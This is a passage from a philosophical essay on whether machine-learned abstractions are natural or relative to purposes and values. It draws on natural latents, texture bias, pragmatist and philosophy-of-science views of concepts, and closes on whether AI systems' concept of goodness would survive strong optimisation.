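All the recovery theorems assume that the world has a true set of latents, and leave open whether a learner would need that particular set. Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2025), instead ask when two learners with different latents can translate between them. They divide the data into parts and define a *natural latent* by two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, the parts provide no further information about one another.
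- Redundancy: the latent can be worked out from any single part.

If two learners assign the same probabilities to the data, and each has a latent that meets both conditions for the same parts, then each latent is a function of the other. For example, if the data has two parts, redundancy lets us calculate the first learner's latent from either part alone, with the same answer. Mediation makes the parts independent once we know the second learner's latent. Two independent calculations can always agree only if the answer is fixed given the second latent, so the second latent must determine the first. The same argument works in the other direction, and an approximate version of the theorem covers latents that nearly meet the conditions.

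In the toy world, the two parts are shape and texture. When they always match, the animal's kind, cat or elephant, is a natural latent, because either cue reveals it and, once it is known, neither cue adds information about the other. When they match 90 per cent of the time, no exact natural latent exists. Shape satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because texture leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about shape. Texture fails redundancy by the same amount, so these conditions don't favour shape over texture.

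Whether a feature is a natural latent also depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are small patches of the animal's surface, texture comes close to being one, because every patch shows it, while few patches reveal much about the overall shape. If the parts are separate photographs of the same animal, both shape and texture may qualify. A defender of natural abstractions can answer that the local structure of physical things makes some divisions much more reasonable than others. That seems to rule out bizarre divisions, but it doesn't decide between patches and whole photographs, which are both reasonable.

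Real image training is far from meeting the theorem's main assumption. An ordinary classifier doesn't assign probabilities to pictures, and two generative models trained on the same photographs assign them only approximately the same probabilities. The theorem guarantees a translation between learners that use a natural latent, but it doesn't imply that a learner will use one when one exists.

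## The argument from this evidence to purpose-relativity, and the replies

The experiments and theorems concern what networks encode and use. Purpose-relativity goes further, because it explains the differences between networks by what the networks are for. The argument that connects the two has four steps:

1. The features that a network learns vary with its training objective and its training data.
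2. People choose the objective and the data, and these choices express their purposes.
3. So the abstractions that a machine forms are relative to somebody's purposes.
4. So nobody can wholly separate a machine's model of the world from values.

This reconstruction joins claims that different writers make separately. Philosophers have long defended versions of its last two steps for human concepts. Most of the recent dispute about machines concerns the earlier steps.

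The evidence for the opening premise is uneven. Changing the data clearly changes what a network learns, but few experiments have changed only the objective. Architecture also matters, as do the network's random initial weights, which don't reflect anyone's purpose.

### Concepts as tools

The idea that concepts serve purposes is much older than neural networks. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that no property is absolutely essential to a thing. The essential fact about paper is that it takes ink if someone is writing on it, but that it's combustible if they need to light a fire and have nothing else to burn. In James's view, a thing's essence is whichever property matters so much to a person's interests that the person can neglect the rest. "The only meaning of essences is teleological," he wrote, meaning that it depends on ends or purposes. His reason was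 that people think in order to act and can do only one thing at a time.

Nelson Goodman made much the same point about similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). When suitcases go through an airport, a bystander may notice their shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares more about their weight and the passengers about their destination. Each would group the same suitcases differently. Watanabe reached a related conclusion by counting properties in his ugly duckling theorem.

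In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) looked for such differences among taxonomists, park maintenance workers and landscape workers. The taxonomists and maintenance workers sorted trees largely by physical features, though they weighted the features differently. The landscape workers sorted trees by how people use them in landscaping. When asked which trees would share some further property, the taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned in line with their own sortings, but the landscape workers didn't. The landscape workers apparently had categories for their job and could set them aside when the question changed.

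Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, applies the idea to science. A theory's ontology is the set of things that exist if the theory is true. Danks argues that the best theory depends partly on the goal, so two theories of the same subject can have incompatible ontologies even though each is best for a reasonable scientific goal. One of his two case studies uses artificial causal systems to compare predicting an outcome from observations with predicting it after an intervention. For example, a barometer's reading helps to forecast a storm, but moving its needle does not prevent the storm. The variables that are best for one goal may therefore be bad for the other. The other case study concerns how scientists should divide the ocean into regions.

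Ludwig (2015) makes a closely similar step from goals to values in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*. Suppose a zoo has Bengal tigers and Sumatran tigers, and someone asks whether it has two tiger species. Under the biological species concept, populations that can produce fertile offspring together belong to one species, so the answer is no. Under the phylogenetic concept, a species is the smallest recognisable cluster of organisms with a shared line of descent, so the answer is yes. Biologists choose between such concepts according to what they want to explain, and Ludwig argues that this often depends on social and practical values. If so, the truth of many scientific statements depends on those values too. The argument about machines has the same structure, but it concerns a network's features instead of a scientist's ontology.

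Ludwig also mentions Hilary Putnam's argument that description and evaluation are inseparable in some concepts. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling an act cruel both describes it and condemns it.

### The valley of confused abstractions

One reply to the argument is that texture bias is not evidence about capable learners. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has sketched how the ease of interpreting models changes as they grow stronger. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer to people again, though they may become alien beyond that level. Defenders of natural abstractions call the middle range, where interpretability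 dips, the valley of confused abstractions, and some of them place texture-biased CNNs there.

They point out that these networks learn from still photographs, whereas people learned to see in a world of moving, solid objects. Someone who meets a tiger needs to notice a large orange shape coming closer more than the pattern of its fur. If they are right, networks trained on video should rely more on shape than networks trained on photographs do, and texture bias should fade as networks improve. They would roughly expect both the rise of shape bias with scale and the greater similarity among stronger models. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a 2021 paper used the name "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's opening line about happy families, for the possibility that successful models are all alike while unsuccessful ones fail in different ways.

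The valley explains some of the evidence badly. Probes found plenty of information about shape in networks that classified images by texture, so those networks had formed an abstraction of shape. The networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on satellite images relied on texture more than the others did because texture distinguishes fields from forests, and it would be just as useful to a stronger network.

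Tiny changes to a photograph can make a classifier give an absurd answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) found that the patterns behind such errors predict the labels, even though they mean nothing to people. Networks trained on data in which only these patterns were informative still did well on ordinary photographs, and the patterns also worked for networks of other designs. So different networks can converge on features that people don't share. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim about convergence, but counts against its claim that the shared abstractions are the human ones.

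Even so, the objection is a good reason to doubt broad conclusions drawn from small networks. Most of the controlled comparisons of objectives used small networks trained on one narrow task, and nobody knows whether the observed differences would persist in much more capable networks.

### The pixel game, for one player and for two

Even if the differences persist, narrow learners might still be using different parts of a single stock of abstractions that the world supplies, as a defender argues in a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*. The essay's thought experiment is a good test of this because it is small enough for us to count everything in it.

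System A's goal divides the board into a top half and a bottom half. If A could use a program of any length, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares and would need no abstractions. If its program has to be short, it can use one rule for each half instead. So the abstraction "top half" comes partly from A's goal and partly from the limit on its memory. System B likewise needs one rule for the rim and another for the middle.

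An experimenter could reward A for any of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) patterns of black and white on the board. Nearly all of these are random scatters, which no program can describe much more briefly than a full list of squares. Only a tiny minority, such as halves, rims, stripes and checkerboards, have short descriptions. So even in this game, the layout of the board provides something like a limited stock of patterns, and the goal determines which one a learner uses.

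The essay reports a suggestion that would make this idea more precise. Perhaps a small change in a system's goal changes its abstractions only slightly, and only a contrived, complicated goal produces very strange ones. The essay's author had not found any work that measures this. A relativist can also object that "short" depends on the language of the program. Halves are short to describe in a language with rows and columns, but might not be in one that gave each square an arbitrary serial number. That objection is more convincing for an artificial board than for the physical world, where things mostly affect what is near them, so almost any learner has a reason to track position.

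A commenter under the essay changed the game by putting A and B on the same board, which produces four regions.

| Region | Squares | A wants | B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Top half, middle | 8 | Black | Black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | White | White |
| Bottom half, middle | 8 | White | Black |

The systems agree about 18 squares and disagree about the other 18. To protect its score, A has to predict which squares B will flip back. A already distinguishes the halves, so the simplest way to make that prediction is to distinguish the rim from the middle as well. B has the same reason to learn about the halves. If both can learn this, they end up with the same abstractions despite having different goals, which is a counterexample to the essay's claim that two systems need similar goals to converge.

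Purpose still plays a part, though. The difference between rim and middle matters to A only because B's goal depends on it and A's score depends on what B does. If they played on separate boards, A could watch B and still gain nothing by learning B's categories. The essay makes a similar point about honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. People can learn what the dance means, but it took years of study by researchers who wanted to understand bees. Learners have a reason to share abstractions when they need to predict the same things, which can happen even when their goals are quite different.

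Defenders of natural abstractions think it happens nearly always for capable agents. They argue that even an agent that wanted particular atoms in particular places would think in terms of ordinary objects, because simulating every atom would take vastly more computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about alien minds. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours for purely predictive matters such as electrons, but to differ far more where they involve the AI itself, such as its idea of what is easy to understand.

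The network experiments rarely test whether the stock is discrete. Low neighbour overlap between two networks can mean that one lacks a feature, or that both have it but one gives it more weight. Only in the first case would the networks have drawn different entries from the stock.

### When the objective defeats the purpose

The second premise treats the choice of an objective as an expression of purpose. The pneumonia classifier is a difficult case for this premise because the researchers chose the loss and the data to detect disease, but the network learned to recognise hospitals. That abstraction was relative to the loss and the data, yet it worked against the researchers' purpose.

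Two teams with different purposes could train the same network. One might want to diagnose pneumonia and the other to study how classifiers exploit differences between hospitals. If both use the same X-rays, labels, loss, architecture and random starting numbers, they get the same network, with the same features. Networks trained for the same purpose can also differ. Shi and colleagues trained networks whose contrastive losses differed only in temperature, a technical setting, and the networks arranged pictures differently even though their purpose was the same.

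People also make many training choices out of habit. Random cropping increases texture bias, but no one adopted it to make networks rely on texture. Recolouring pictures for contrastive training, by contrast, reflects a judgement about what matters. So the premise is true of recolouring, but it is false of cropping, or true only in a very weak sense.

A relativist could respond that the purpose comes from the training process. Biologists say that a heart is for pumping blood, although no designer intended it, because natural selection favoured hearts that did so. In the same way, a feature could be for whatever it did that lowered the loss, even if people wanted something else. This is a sensible way to talk about function, and it preserves the claim that abstractions are relative to something like a purpose. But it makes the last step of the argument harder to reach, because a feature whose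 purpose is just to lower a loss need not reflect anybody's values.

The machine case also differs from the one James described. A person who needs a fire sees the paper differently because the need is their own. An image classifier has no needs, and its features stay fixed after training even when its user wants something else. The vision-language models are a closer parallel because their answers shifted between shape and texture with the wording of the prompt, but their features had also formed already.

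### Selecting among patterns that are already there

James's paper burns whether or not anyone is cold. This suggests a reading on which purposes select among patterns that are already in the world. The philosopher John Dupré defends a view of this kind, which he calls promiscuous realism, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). On this view, there are many ways to classify the same things, several of them pick out real divisions, and which one to use depends on the purpose. A cook and a botanist can divide the same plants differently without either being mistaken. As Danks notes, Dupré applies this pluralism to everyday concepts as well as scientific ones.

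Ludwig leaves room for such realism. Many philosophers think of a natural kind as a cluster of properties that reliably occur together. Sorting organisms by who breeds with whom picks out one set of clusters, and sorting them by their place in an ecosystem picks out another that partly overlaps with it. The breeding criterion doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, so biologists who study those need a different concept. The clusters exist whichever way biologists sort organisms, and Ludwig has to assume only that no single division is best for every purpose. A philosopher who thinks there is exactly one correct way to divide nature into kinds would reject this, but Ludwig observes that such philosophers usually confine the claim to fundamental physics.

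Much of the evidence about networks fits this realist reading well. Fur, outlines, traces of a hospital's equipment and dust in front of a galaxy are all really present in the images, and each objective or dataset made only some of these properties worth encoding.

Similarity is harder for the realist to account for. Neural collapse puts the average representations of all classes equally far apart, however alike the things in them are. This spacing comes from the list of labels, not from the world. Two networks might therefore select the same real features and still differ in which things they represent as alike. Goodman thought that similarity depends on context in this way.

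Laura Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (2015) makes naturalness a matter of degree. On her account, a category is natural if it serves the aims and abilities of a wide range of possible agents, including us. This isn't realism in the usual sense, because the definition still refers to purposes, but natural kinds no longer depend much on any particular purpose. The counterpart in a network would be a feature that is useful for many different training objectives. Wentworth gives a reason to expect many such features. He argues that science could not work as it does unless a small amount of information about one part of the world were often enough to make predictions about distant parts.

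The answer then depends on what counts as a wide range of agents or objectives. For instance, the features that stayed the same when the loss changed in the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues had served only several versions of one purpose.

### From purposes to values

Even if all machine abstractions depended on purposes, it wouldn't follow that they were evaluative. Scientists who agree about every moral and political question could still differ in which of the two goals that Danks compares they have, predicting from observations or predicting after an intervention. Danks traces the resulting pluralism to the fact that we can't know the world's objects directly, and says that it doesn't rest on any particular claim about values.

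Ludwig would reply that what scientists want to predict depends on what people care about. The biological species concept proved useful by distinguishing mosquitoes that look almost the same, which helped to explain where malaria occurred in Europe. That success seems important because people care about malaria. Sometimes a classification has more direct practical stakes. Recognising the Alabama sturgeon, a rare river fish, as a separate species would place it on the endangered species list, and an industrial group along the river fought this until a lawsuit in 2000 secured the fish's protection.

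But a value can explain why someone uses a description without being part of its content. Once people have settled on a definition of "species", whether the sturgeon meets it is a question of fact, and those who want to build on the river have to give the same answer as those who want to save the fish. Ludwig considers a version of this reply, in which scientists report only conditional results, such as that the zoo has two species under one concept and one under the other. He grants that this often works but objects that researchers frequently have to choose a concept before they can collect any data.

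Anyone who trains a network also has to choose a loss and a set of pictures. Once the network is trained, however, people of any outlook can check a conditional claim such as "Trained on these pictures with this loss, the network encodes colour poorly." People's values might explain why they built the network, but those values don't affect whether the claim is true.

Putnam's point about mixed concepts shows where the final step succeeds. ImageNet's many dog breeds reflect somebody's interest in dogs, but that interest doesn't decide whether a given dog is a beagle. The toxic-comment data that Li, Kumar and Pathak used are different, because to call a comment toxic is partly to condemn it. People who disagree about what is offensive would label the same comments differently, and a network trained on their labels would learn to predict those judgements. Values then affect what the network's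 categories mean as well as the decision to have them.

They also enter when people decide how a network should weigh its features. Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds improved accuracy on the worst-scoring group but lowered the average. Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how much each kind of mistake matters, and no measurement can determine it. Philosophers of science make the same point about accepting a hypothesis on uncertain evidence, and Ludwig lists it among the standard arguments against value-free science. But the retraining left the features unchanged, so this argument is about how a network uses its model of the world.

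A model can also contain information about values without being shaped by them, because any system that predicts people well has to represent what they care about. Wentworth thinks it very likely that the *things* people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values themselves, which differ a good deal between cultures.

### What learners share besides the world

Supporters of natural abstractions can point to the agreement among large models trained in different ways. The relativist replies that, besides describing the same world, these models all learn from pictures and texts that people chose to make and depend on instruments that people designed for their own use. An ordinary camera records roughly the band of light that human eyes can see, at a level of detail that suits human viewers, and a microphone covers the range of human hearing. On this view, models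 that agree have converged on a representation of the world as humans perceive it. A model trained only on simulations of galaxies or folding proteins might form features with no counterpart in ImageNet.

An obvious response is to train one very capable system on all these sources. The relativist replies that the system would still represent the world as people have measured it. It also might not yield a single description, because the theories physicists use at different scales don't always merge smoothly.

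This is a good reason not to infer too much from agreement between models, but it doesn't show that the agreement comes from human purposes. Astronomers and physicists also build instruments that detect things no human sense can, and the results often surprise them. People who are deaf and blind can learn to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and can master most of the concepts that others have. They learn these concepts from people who already have them, so the example isn't decisive, but it suggests that the same abstractions can be learned through very different senses.

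The dispute extends to Wentworth's favourite example, the box of gas. Critics argue that even here the large-scale description depends on choices that the molecules don't dictate. Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale state. In classical physics these arrangements vary continuously, so one has to divide them into small cells before counting:

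entropy = k × log(V / v) = k × log V − k × log v

Here k is a constant, V is the total volume of the arrangements that fit the state, and v is the volume of one cell. Classical theory does not fix v, but the choice matters little because changing v shifts the entropy of every state by the same amount, so the differences between states stay the same. The choice of which large-scale quantities define a state matters more. Wentworth can answer that only a few such quantities remain predictable after many collisions.

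He still has to assume some way of dividing the gas into parts, and he thinks the local structure of physics provides it. A critic in the discussion of his work replied that physicists often use descriptions that aren't local. For example, they may describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it, so each new variable depends on all the particles.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts part of each side's case. It lists several things that learners can share, from most general to most particular: the laws of physics, a similar size and pace of life, similar senses, and data produced by people. On this view, any aliens subject to our physics should have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and rough objects. Aliens of about our size should also have concepts of liquids, containers and paths, and those that study the Earth should have concepts of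 apples and money. The most basic abstractions should be very widespread, because every physical system has limited computing power and benefits from compressing its data. An apple contains something like 10²⁵ microscopic quantities, but for many predictions its position and momentum are enough.

The essay's main example of a less secure abstraction comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier labels ordinary pictures of apples as a person would. After a tiny, deliberate change, it may label the picture a toaster with high confidence, while the person still sees an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several copies of each picture at different resolutions and required consistent answers across the copies. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, turning an elephant into a dinosaur made the picture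 greener and added spikes. The essay concludes that human-like visual abstractions depend on a constraint in the classifier's design as well as on the pictures. This is evidence against the idea that photographs alone are enough, though it leaves open whether a sufficiently capable learner would discover the same constraint by itself.

Some readers of the essay doubted that its position is distinct. One held that the natural abstraction hypothesis assumes only two shared pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, and would be uninteresting if learners had to share more. If prediction and economy count as purposes, then convergence on natural abstractions is convergence among learners with the same purposes, and strong purpose-relativity is true but nearly empty. If they don't count, then strong purpose-relativity predicts that learners that share only these two pressures will form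 different abstractions, so it could turn out to be false.

Another reader thought that the hypotheses differ over whether the world has a preferred measure of similarity. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If natural abstractions are clusters of similar things, one of these descriptions has to be the preferred one. A defender replied with an example in which points are drawn from two overlapping groups and then smoothly distorted until no clusters are visible. The shortest account of how the points arose still includes two groups, so a learner could recover the concept without relying on distance. This reply requires unrelated learners to share a preference for short explanations rather than for one measure of similarity, which is much more plausible.

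The essay's author cares about the difference between natural and convergent abstractions mainly because of moral concepts. Some people believe that language models such as Claude Opus 3 have acquired a general abstraction of goodness from human writing. Stronger systems should keep that abstraction if it is natural. If it is only convergent, it might match ours in ordinary cases but differ under strong optimisation, as the classifier's concept of an apple does. One commenter guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another suggested that human moral instincts suit a social primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated members, and that intelligent creatures with ant-like societies might not share them.
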